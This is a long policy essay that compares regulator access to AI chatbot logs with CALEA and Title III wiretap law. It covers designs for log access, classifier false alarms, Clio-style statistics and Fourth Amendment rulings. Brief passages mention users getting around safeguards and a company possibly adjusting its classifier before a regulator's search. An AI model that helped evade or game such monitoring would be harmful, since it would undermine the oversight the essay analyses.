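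The best argument for this design is the independence it gives the regulator, which could look for dangers the company had not thought of. If the regulator received streams from several companies, it might also notice a person moving between them, which no other design makes as easy.

Storage would be a minor obstacle. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at roughly 29,000 messages a second. Harvard Gazette (2025) gives a slightly higher total of 2.6 billion a day. If each message and its reply took up four kilobytes, a day's text would total about ten terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. Agents' sessions, images and sound would add a great deal, but the main limit would be the regulator's ability to interpret the text.

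Nearly all of a live feed of AI logs would be irrelevant to a safety regulator. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80 percent of conversations, and that more than 70 percent of use is unrelated to work. A raw feed would therefore be largely a record of people's private lives, and intruders would have a second place to steal it from.

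### A query interface

In this design, the logs stay on the company's computers. The regulator submits a question, and the company runs it over the logs and returns the answer. The regulator might ask, "How many users asked for help making a nerve agent last week, and how often did the model refuse?" It could also have a question run continuously and receive an alert when the number rises sharply.

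Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the closest real example, a pilot the company ran in 2026. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote questions about the conversations, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and software grouped the answers. The researchers received the categories and their sizes but never saw a conversation.

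They still learned things a regulator might want to know. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR is using its data to estimate how much time coding agents save, and it plans to investigate how far AI speeds up research. That bears on the automation of AI development, a risk that several bills before Congress address.

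The pilot was slow, however, as the partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the results in August. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the steps in between. Each group tested its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions. Anthropic then ran them on real data and checked every category by hand. An automated system with standing permission could be much faster, but it would have to skip some of these checks.

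The wording of questions also caused problems. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude traffic, and Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. A regulator that relied on a badly worded question might wrongly accuse a company or miss a real problem.

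A query interface also gives the company a good deal of control over what outsiders see. In the pilot, Anthropic removed or altered categories that described how people got around its safeguards. These categories covered less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study. Withholding them from published research is sensible, but they are what a safety regulator would most want to see, so a legal right to query the logs would need to include them.

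Narrow questions can also expose individuals. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. Even if the company hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. This does not identify the person, but a regulator who could keep asking questions could keep narrowing the group.

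### A terminal on company premises

An examiner could instead read the logs at the company's offices. The company would provide a computer that can display entries but not change or copy them, and the system would record every search. The examiner might open the conversation about the medicines, check how the classifier scored it, and leave with notes. CALEA's provision for emergency taps on a carrier's premises is loosely similar.

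Companies already restrict their own staff's access to logs in similar ways. Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations in a secure environment, and OpenAI limited access to the chats it preserved for the court. Giving an outside examiner access to such a system would probably be easier than building a secure feed.

This is the best of the five designs for checking whether a company is telling the truth, because an examiner can compare the company's reports with the actual conversations, including ones the company did not flag. The government would not hold a copy of everyone's chats.

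Reading randomly chosen messages from a live feed would work badly for finding rare dangers. An examiner who read 500 messages a day for 250 working days would read 125,000 in a year. If one message in a million is dangerous, the examiner would have about a 12 percent chance of seeing at least one. To be useful, the examiner would have to start from the company's flags, complaints or a specific suspicion. Round-the-clock live coverage would also require several shifts of staff at every company.

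### A feed of flagged events

In this design, the company's classifier scores each exchange, and only those above a set threshold go further. A second model or an employee may check those exchanges. The system then replaces the user's name with a code and sends the exchange to the regulator, which would need separate authority to learn who the person was. The question about two medicines would normally stay with the company, unless the classifier misclassified it as a plan to take an overdose.

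De Mello Barreto outlines a strict version of such a system. The software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. The law could forbid companies from sending unflagged conversations in bulk, require them to delete data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it, and bar police from using the data to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board could watch for gradual expansion of the system, and users could sue over improper access.

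These limits would protect most users, but the regulator would see only what the classifier flagged. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a model that rated how concerning each conversation was. Across groups of similar conversations, the two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

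The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31 percent of a group that involved unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and often overlooking sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. A missed flag doesn't always mean the user got what they wanted, because the model may have refused. The comparison is imperfect because it treats another model's judgement as the truth, and the classifiers may have improved in the two years since. But it still shows why a regulator should also receive a small random sample of unflagged conversations, or inspect such a sample at a terminal.

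A company that must report its flags has a reason to produce fewer of them. De Mello Barreto makes the same point about duties to report crimes, which may discourage companies from looking for them. Legislators could set a minimum standard for screening, but forcing companies to search their users' messages raises constitutional questions that a duty to report does not.

### Aggregate statistics

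Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, turns conversations into statistics without anyone reading them. It is also the system behind the 2026 pilot. For the question about the medicines, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes a short description, such as "asks whether two medicines are safe together", leaving out anything that identifies the user.
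2. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
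5. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A further model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
7. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can move from "health" to "drug interactions".

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the auditors' method detected no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a regulator could afford large samples.

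The 94 percent figure covers only topics. Anthropic warns that its 2024 paper did not validate Clio's judgements about how a model behaved or how a user felt, and a safety regulator would care about behaviour at least as much as topics. The summaries also tend to exaggerate. They may describe ordinary guidance on a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

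OpenAI publishes statistics of this second kind. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) bases some of its findings on a 0.1 percent sample of recent users, whose messages a classifier sorts into 53 categories. The sample excludes banned users, which makes sense in a study of ordinary use but removes many of the people a safety regulator would want to know about. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also excludes Codex and the enterprise and education products. Anthropic's pilot excluded business customers and the API. Because of these exclusions, a regulator could not adopt either company's published figures as its measure of risk without adjustment.

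Clio can't isolate one dangerous conversation because it discards small groups. For safety work, Anthropic uses a different version that keeps them, skips the privacy audit, and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this version to find the spam network and accounts reselling access to Claude. The privacy of the statistics depends on settings that the operator can change, so a law would have to specify which version the regulator gets.

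Even the private version may not be completely safe. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that such summaries can leak private facts, and argues that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical.

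### Why a good detector would produce mostly false alarms

A raw stream and a feed of flagged events both rely on software to pick out dangerous messages. Suppose people send 2.5 billion messages a day and one in a million is dangerous. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. This detector is probably better than any real one would be on such varied text.

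There would be 2,500 dangerous messages a day, of which the detector would catch 2,475. It would also flag 0.1 percent of almost 2.5 billion harmless messages, or about 2.5 million. Only about one flag in a thousand would be real. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *w* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then:

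share of flags that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

The formula does not include the number of messages, so growth increases the workload without changing the odds. The figure of 2.5 billion messages a day dates from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that OpenAI's head of consumer products put weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026. If each user sends as many messages as before, the daily total is now about 4.3 billion.

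| | Mid-2025 | November 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Dangerous messages | 2,500 | 4,300 |
| Dangerous messages caught | 2,475 | 4,257 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 25 | 43 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2.5 million | 4.3 million |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If checking a flag took one minute, the November volume would keep about 9,000 people busy for eight hours every day. The estimate covers only ChatGPT, and it may be low, since OpenAI reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

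The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If one message in 10,000 were dangerous, about 9 percent of flags would be real, which a large team might be able to handle. A broad definition of danger would make the system look more accurate, but it would also bring many more people under suspicion. If one message in a million were dangerous, half the flags would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged about one harmless message in a million, a thousandth of the rate the example assumes.

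A second detector that was as accurate as the first and made completely unrelated mistakes would narrow the 2.5 million flags to about 2,450 real ones and 2,500 false ones. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a harmless security question that one model flags as an attack will often be flagged by another. Reading the rest of the conversation or the account's history would probably help more. The company already has that context and can check it before sending anything, whereas a regulator would need to collect much more about each person to do the same.

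### Following a suspect and searching everyone

A CALEA wiretap starts with a person the police already suspect. If agents used the same detector on the messages of a suspect who mentions a crime in one message out of a hundred, ten out of every eleven flags would be correct. Each flag is far more likely to be correct than before because the earlier investigation singled out this suspect.

Officials monitoring a live feed of all conversations would start without suspects, so nearly everyone the software flagged would have done nothing dangerous. At mid-2025 volume, a feed of flagged messages with no further checks would send the government more than 900 million harmless messages a year.

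A regulator could reasonably want flagged messages to check whether the company's safeguards work, rather than to find suspects, and false alarms are useful evidence about that. Reading a random sample of a few thousand flags would be enough to show roughly what share are real. To measure how many dangerous messages the classifier misses, the regulator could send its own test messages and count how many the company catches. A live feed could not measure this directly, because nobody knows how many dangerous messages went unflagged.

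Searching everyone's logs makes more sense after an incident has given officials something specific to look for. For example, an attacker may have used the same unusual prompt from many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic found a coordinated group through identical complex instructions. Very few innocent people would have typed the same text, so a search for it would raise few false alarms. A query interface could run that search across all stored logs and return only the matches, so the regulator would get results quickly enough in an emergency without keeping a permanent copy of everyone's conversations.

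## Who authorises each wiretap and who checks it, compared with access by a regulator

CALEA requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, but it does not give anyone permission to listen. Police get that permission from a judge under other laws, and a telephone company employee then has to switch the tap on. A regulator with a live feed of AI logs would usually need neither a judge's permission nor an employee's action. Lawmakers could adapt most wiretap safeguards to AI, but the employee's role is the hardest to copy because the regulator would be inspecting the employee's own company.

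### A capability, not a power to listen

In 2004 a Department of Justice official told a House subcommittee that "CALEA itself does not authorize wiretaps or pen registers". That authority comes from other statutes, chiefly Title III for criminal investigations. An agency without that authority gains nothing from CALEA. Title III allows only the FBI or another agency responsible for investigating the crime in question to conduct federal wiretaps, so a purely civil AI regulator could not get a wiretap order.

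One drawback of this division is that Congress can loosen the limits on listening, which are in other laws, without amending CALEA. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2023) show that Congress has many times added crimes to the list that justifies a wiretap since 1968. In 2001 it also let agents pass foreign intelligence from a wiretap to intelligence, immigration and defence officials. Neither change required carriers to build anything new. Similarly, once companies had built a feed of AI logs, a later law could let more agencies use it.

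### What a judge has to find

Suppose federal agents want to tap a suspected drug dealer's phone. A senior Justice Department official must first approve the application, which the agents then make to a judge in writing and under oath. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the judge can grant it only after finding:

- probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime on the statute's list
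- probable cause to believe that the tap will pick up communications about that crime
- that normal methods of investigation have failed, or that they appear unlikely to work or too dangerous
- in most cases, probable cause to believe that the suspect commonly uses the phone or that someone is using it in connection with the crime

The long list of crimes includes murder, kidnapping and espionage, but also bribing a bank official and stealing from an interstate shipment. For text and other electronic communications, Title III allows interception in investigations of any federal felony.

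The rule about other methods is also weaker than it sounds. Agents only have to tell the judge how the investigation has gone and why ordinary methods are difficult. The Justice Department official told Congress in 2004 that agents use electronic surveillance only as a last resort, but the law does not require this, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Kirk Tang Yuk* (2018).

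An order lasts as long as the agents need to achieve its purpose, up to 30 days. To extend it, they must apply again and report what they have learned or explain why they have learned nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits* advises prosecutors to support an extension with direct quotations from the tap, including a recent one. The judge can also require progress reports while the tap runs.

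Agents on a wiretap must intercept as little irrelevant conversation as possible. If the suspects speak in code or a foreign language and no expert is available, the agents may record everything and sort it afterwards. Software that screens a bulk feed of AI logs would similarly collect everything before sorting it, but it would do this to all users instead of particular suspects.

When the order expires, the judge seals the recordings to protect them from tampering. Within 90 days, the judge must normally notify the people named in the order about the tap. The judge can also notify others whose conversations the agents picked up, and can postpone notice for good cause.

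If the tap was unlawful, no court, grand jury or regulatory body may receive the recordings, or anything the agents learned from them, as evidence. But this rule covers only spoken communications. If the police intercept typed messages in breach of Title III, the defendant can have them excluded only by showing a breach of the Constitution. Most chatbot conversations are typed, so an AI law that copied Title III would leave those conversations without one of its strongest protections.

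In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officers may start listening without an order but must apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats the interception as a violation, and the judge must notify the person named in the application.

### Easier orders and a secret court

The police need much less to get call-identifying information. A judge issues a pen register order when an officer certifies that the information is relevant, without looking for probable cause, and the order can last for 60 days. Relevance would be a poor standard for an AI regulator, because almost any log entry is relevant to whether a company's safeguards work.

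The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) sets out a separate system for foreign-intelligence wiretaps. A court that normally meets in secret decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government does not always have to show that the target has committed a crime.

In 2025 the government also used section 702 of FISA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Under that section the court approved general rules for choosing targets and handling data, usually for a year at a time, without approving each target. This arrangement is closer to what a regulator would want than an ordinary wiretap order. But officials still had to choose particular targets, which they would not do with a feed of all AI logs.

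### The telephone company's employee

Section 105 of CALEA (47 U.S.C. 1004, in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*) adds a check inside the telephone company. It requires carriers to ensure that a tap on their switching premises is activated only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". Agents therefore cannot turn on the tap themselves from their own office.

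The House Judiciary Committee's version of the bill required a carrier employee to act but did not make the carrier responsible for ensuring that the tap was lawful. The final Act added that responsibility and required the FCC to write rules for the employees to follow.

The CALEA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require each carrier to appoint a senior officer or employee to take responsibility for wiretaps, and to give the police a contact they can reach at any hour. Before activating a tap, staff need both legal authorisation, usually a signed court order, and the carrier's own authorisation under its internal procedures.

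The carrier must also keep a signed record of every tap, including any that happened without permission. The record has to state:

- the telephone number or circuit
- when the tap started
- which officer presented the authorisation
- who signed the authorisation
- what kind of tap it was
- which employee was responsible

Carriers file their procedures with the FCC, which can order changes. If a carrier discovers unlawful surveillance on its premises, or finds that an unauthorised person has compromised a lawful tap, it must tell the affected law enforcement agencies within a reasonable time.

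These rules leave gaps. Carriers do not have to record when a tap ended, and each carrier decides what counts as a reasonable time to keep the record. The FCC reviews carriers' procedures but does not routinely review individual taps. Carriers must report a breach to the police, but the rules do not require them to tell the customer whose calls were overheard.

The employee's check is also limited to whether a judge signed the order, whether it is still in force and whether the telephone number matches. The employee cannot assess the evidence behind the order. Still, an agent without an order must deceive or recruit someone at the carrier to get a tap, and a lawful tap leaves a record that the agency does not control.

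Under CALEA, a carrier employee must activate each tap, so the government has no unattended live connection of its own. Once the tap is active, copies of the calls reach the agency automatically, without anyone at the carrier approving each one. The connection carries only one subscriber's communications, and the order behind it expires within 30 days unless a judge renews it. Live access for a regulator, by contrast, usually means a connection that is always on and covers every user.

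Even if CALEA applied to AI companies, section 105 might not protect their logs. The FCC had ruled that the section required carriers to secure their wider networks. In November 2025 it withdrew that ruling and read the section as covering only interception during transmission, which excludes stored data (*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025). A regulator who opened a log entry seconds after the service saved it could argue that this was not interception. An AI law would need to state that its gatekeeper rule also covers stored entries.

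### What the public learns about wiretaps

Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. This was 24 percent fewer than in 2024 and 58 percent fewer than in 2015. The biggest drop was at the Drug Enforcement Administration, which reported 416 wiretaps, down from 1,157 in 2024, and said the earlier figure reflected its clearing of a backlog. Drug offences were the most serious crime in 51 percent of applications. The average wiretap ran for 47 days, though one in California lasted 330.

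Courts authorised 856 wiretaps in 1991, before CALEA, and the annual number has since only about doubled despite enormous growth in communications. This supports the view that a built-in capability need not lead to mass wiretapping if the legal authority stays narrow. But the evidence is limited because the count leaves out stored messages and phone records, from which police can now get a great deal.

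The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, including installation and monitoring staff. That figure covers only the 804 orders with cost data, and a single report can badly distort such an average. The 2023 average was about $1.7 million, which the U.S. Courts attribute to one investigation in Suffolk, New York, with a reported cost of $4.5 billion. That cost is probably an error, since it is about nine times the fund Congress authorised for CALEA.

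Judges almost never refuse a wiretap application. In 2015 they approved 4,148 and refused none, according to Paganini (2016). In 2013 they refused one of 3,577, according to International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%* (2014). The written summary for 2025 does not mention refusals.

The low refusal rate alone doesn't show how careful judges are. Critics can reasonably take it as a sign that judges approve whatever the government submits, especially since the suspect is not there to object. But prosecutors have good reason to submit only strong cases, because each application takes a lot of work and needs senior approval. A judge can also ask for more evidence or narrow an order before signing it, and neither counts as a refusal.

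Most of what agents intercept is irrelevant, even when they begin with a suspect and a judge's approval. The 2025 summary does not give the overall share of intercepts that were incriminating, but it was 22 percent in 2005, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005*. Comparitech, a technology research site, calculated from court data that it was 13 percent in 2019, or about 3.6 million of 27.4 million interceptions. The taps picked up 777,840 people, about 167 for every order.

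Prosecutors had not supplied usable reports for 329 of the 2025 orders, in some cases perhaps to protect continuing investigations. Those who do report may be counting different things. Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which found that every county prosecutor might interpret the form differently. All the study's participants agreed that the reporting law was out of date.

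The count in U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) also excludes FISA wiretaps, wiretaps to which one party to the conversation consented, and pen registers that agents use without a wiretap. The intelligence agencies publish separate FISA statistics each year. Readers can learn roughly how many criminal wiretaps there were, what crimes they concerned and how many arrests followed (5,633 in 2025), but not whether any particular tap was justified, because the judge seals the application.

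### A regulator with no suspect

A regulator's standing feed of AI logs would fail most of the tests for a wiretap order.

| What a wiretap needs | What would happen with a standing feed |
|---|---|
| Probable cause about a person | Impossible to show for nearly all users |
| A suspected crime | Usually none, since the aim is to check the company's safeguards |
| Failure of other methods | Congress might consider this once, when it passed the law |
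| A time limit | None, unless the feed needed regular renewal |
| Minimisation | Possible only if software filtered the logs before delivery |
| Notice | A general warning to everyone who uses the service |
| Exclusion of unlawful evidence | Possible, if Congress extended the rule to typed text |

Supporters of live access could reply that these are the wrong tests. Evidence from a wiretap can send the person under surveillance to prison, while a regulator checks whether a company is following the rules and would normally fine it for breaking them. Supervision is partly meant to find problems that nobody suspects yet, and requiring probable cause would defeat that purpose. Courts have accepted some inspections of businesses on this reasoning.

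The argument is convincing for records about the company itself, such as how often a classifier failed or when engineers changed it. It is much less convincing for conversations, because an official could read the question about the two medicines even though the user who asked it is not the subject of the inspection.

Agents wiretapping a suspect have little reason to keep listening once they have enough evidence, and the law requires them to stop. Supervision has no such end point to limit how much officials collect, because a company's safeguards might work this month and fail the next.

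### Preserving an old power or creating a new one

CALEA's supporters defended it as a way to keep a power the police already had. By 1994, judges had been supervising wiretaps under Title III for 26 years, so Congress could see how the power worked in practice.

Live access to AI logs would have no such history. It would expand what the government can do as well as how quickly it can do it, though supporters might argue that it only speeds up agencies' existing power to subpoena logs. A subpoena covers particular records, and the company can challenge it in court before handing them over. With a live feed, the regulator would have the records before anyone could object, including records it would never have thought to request.

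Congress could still give regulators live access to AI deployment logs, but Title III is a better model for that than CALEA. Congress decided in 1968 who could listen, for what reasons and for how long, and only in 1994 required telephone companies to design their networks for wiretapping. An AI law that followed CALEA alone would require companies to build the connection without settling those questions. Companies and regulators would then have to settle them after regulators had started receiving data.

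### Safeguards that Congress could adapt

A court or an official outside the regulator could review a written plan for access, even though no judge could find probable cause for a general inspection. The plan would name the company and the kinds of log entry to be inspected, explain why statistics or stored samples would not be enough, and set an end date. To renew its access, the regulator would have to report what it had learned, as agents do when they ask to extend a wiretap. To identify a user, it would need a judge's order based on evidence about that person.

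Title III judges and the FISA court usually hear only the government's side before they approve surveillance. Whoever approves access to AI logs should also hear from someone who represents users. The company could argue for itself, but its interests will sometimes differ from its users'. For example, a company might gladly hand over conversations that made its safeguards look good.

The FCC's list of what carriers must record about each wiretap is a useful starting point for regulators' access to AI logs. An AI log system could easily go further by automatically recording every search, every entry an official opened and the time each session ended. The law should set how long these records are kept, and an independent body should hold a copy so that neither the company nor the regulator could alter them unnoticed.

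**Limits on passing data to the police.** Title III sets strict conditions for starting a wiretap but looser ones for using what agents hear. Agents who overhear an unrelated crime may tell other investigators, though they need a judge's approval before they can testify about it. This is reasonable when a judge has already found probable cause for the tap. A regulator would read the logs without probable cause, so the strict check should come before any information leaves the regulator.

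Threats to life would need an exception, and Title III's emergency rule is a good model for it. The regulator could warn the police immediately, and the police would have 48 hours to apply to a judge. If the judge refused, nobody could use the conversation as evidence. This exclusion rule would have to cover typed messages, which Title III's does not.

An annual report could state how many inspections the approver allowed, narrowed and refused, how many conversations officials opened, how many proved relevant, and how many were passed to the police. Counting narrowed requests would make it easier to tell a careful approver from a passive one. These figures should be more reliable than those on wiretaps, because one regulator and a few companies could generate them from access records, while the courts depend on forms from prosecutors across the country.

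### A gatekeeper who works for the company under inspection

Congress could also require an employee of the AI company to approve each use of the system. This would suit a query interface or a terminal on the company's premises, where the regulator makes separate requests. It would do little for a continuous raw stream, because the employee would activate the stream once and it would then run unattended. Requiring the employee to reactivate it every 30 days, and only under a renewed approval, would restore part of the check.

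The main objection is that the company would control its own inspection. In a wiretap, the police are usually investigating a telephone company's customer, not the company, so the employee who activates the tap has no reason to interfere. If a regulator asked an AI company to search for a particular way around its safeguards against biological weapons, the company would learn what the regulator suspected. It might fix the problem at once, which would be good for safety, but it might also find technical reasons to delay, or adjust its classifier before the search ran.

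Removing the gatekeeper would solve this problem, but it would also let the regulator's staff read conversations without anyone outside the agency having to act. A better arrangement would depend on what the regulator is looking for. When it wants to identify a user, the AI company is in much the same position as a telephone company, so a company employee should check the judge's order before releasing the name.

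When the regulator is investigating the company, an outside custodian could run the search. A court or the independent approver should appoint the custodian. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act seem unsuitable for this role because, under that bill, the developer chooses and hires them. The company could receive the access record later, perhaps within the 90 days that Title III normally allows for notice. It could then challenge an improper search without having known about it in advance.

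Some searches will still need the company's engineers, because nobody else understands its systems well enough. For those searches, the law could require a named employee to respond within hours and keep the request secret from the teams under investigation. CALEA imposes a similar duty of secrecy on carriers. The regulator could easily detect and penalise a missed deadline, but it might not notice if a dishonest company broke the secrecy rule.

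## Constitutional and statutory limits on government access to AI conversations

A regulator could probably require AI companies to report statistics and some kinds of dangerous use without violating the Constitution. Requiring a live copy of everyone's conversations would probably be unlawful. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that people can keep constitutional protection for personal records stored by a technology company. But that case concerned police access to phone locations, not regulators' access to chatbot conversations, so neither conclusion is certain.

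The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Officials "search" when they intrude on privacy that a person can reasonably expect. To search for evidence of a crime, they normally need a warrant that is based on probable cause and describes what they will search. If reading a chat log is not a search of the user, the user has no claim under the Amendment, even if officials had no good reason to read it.

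### Whether users keep their rights in a company's records

For decades the government could rely on the third-party doctrine to obtain customer records from companies without a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the telephone numbers a person dials. The Court reasoned that customers had voluntarily given the information to a company and took the risk that the company would tell the police. By that logic, chatbot users have no Fourth Amendment protection for what they type, because they send all of it to a company.

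*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone connected to, and the Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records could show visits to homes, doctors and political offices, so they revealed far more than the cheques in *Miller*. People also did not share them in any meaningful sense, because nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. The Court called its ruling narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

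The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went much further. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its users' location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History.

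Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or attendance at a rally. A time limit also does little to protect people if officials can choose any two hours from a record of everything. She rejected the argument about choice because almost everything people do on a phone requires switching something on, and users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She wrote that Location History works as a "personal journal" and resembles the emails and photographs that people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

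Chat histories fit this reasoning well. A location record shows that someone visited a clinic, while a chat may explain why. But in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerns location. They would combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails stored with a provider.

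The government's best reply is that an email company carries messages between other people, whereas a chatbot user writes to the AI company itself. Someone who writes to a business usually cannot object if the business shows the letter to the police. But Google was also the recipient in *Chatrie*. It collected location data directly from users' phones and used it to improve its apps, and the majority still protected the data. After that ruling, it is hard to argue that people lose their rights merely because the company processes what they send.

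Other facts could weaken a user's claim. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel of privacy lawyers warned that a court might see less privacy in a conversation that passes through several AI agents or outside plug-ins. A government lawyer could also quote OpenAI's terms against any ChatGPT user. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had accepted terms saying that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

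The justices disagreed about how far the ruling reaches. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a person's Google searches still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he doubted that the majority's limits would last. State courts had already split over whether searches are protected. Colorado's highest court protected them in 2023 under the state constitution. Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

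Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. He thought it was, partly because Google called it the user's information in its terms and let users edit or delete it. This approach could also help chatbot users, since OpenAI has said in its terms that users own both their prompts and ChatGPT's responses.

### Searches that include many innocent people

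The Supreme Court decided only that the police had searched Chatrie's data. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant made that search reasonable, which is the question most relevant to a bulk feed. At least 16 of the 19 people whose data Google first produced were never identified to the police. Chatrie called this stage an "unconstitutional general warrant", the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment's drafters wanted to abolish. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument about geofence warrants in 2024.

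Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled against the later stages at once, because they let the police choose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The second-stage data carried no names, but three of the nine phones led to places that included homes, a school and a hospital, and an address can easily identify someone. The majority did not treat the anonymous stages as exempt from the Fourth Amendment, so a regulator could not safely assume that removing names from chats would solve the constitutional problem.

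Judges still disagree about a search limited to one hour, one small area and a known robbery, so a permanent, warrantless search of everyone's conversations would be much harder to defend. In the closest precedent for continuous collection, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 against a Baltimore programme that photographed much of the city from the air for about 12 hours a day, even though people appeared only as dots and the police said they used the images to investigate particular crimes.

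Geofence warrants also show how quickly government demand for data can grow. Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It later moved Location History onto users' phones, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI company could not easily do the same with chats, because its models need readable text.

### What courts have done with chatbot records

By May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Investigators had already obtained such histories from suspects' phones and from AI companies, and used them in cases of arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 cases in two years that used chatbot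 records.

Investigators used the first known federal warrant to OpenAI to try to identify a suspect from a prompt. In 2025 an undercover agent was talking online to a child-exploitation suspect whose real name investigators did not know. The suspect mentioned asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Agents obtained a warrant in Maine for the account that had sent that prompt on about 18 April. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a company able to find one such account could probably also list every account that had sent a common prompt, which would be the chatbot equivalent of a geofence warrant.

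The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI's policy is to give police chat content only under a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. These policies help users, but companies can change them at any time.

In June 2026, a defendant in *United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case in New York, asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would reveal his discussions with his lawyer. She told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, Inner City Press (2026) reported. She then let the warrant stand but left him free to claim privilege over particular items.

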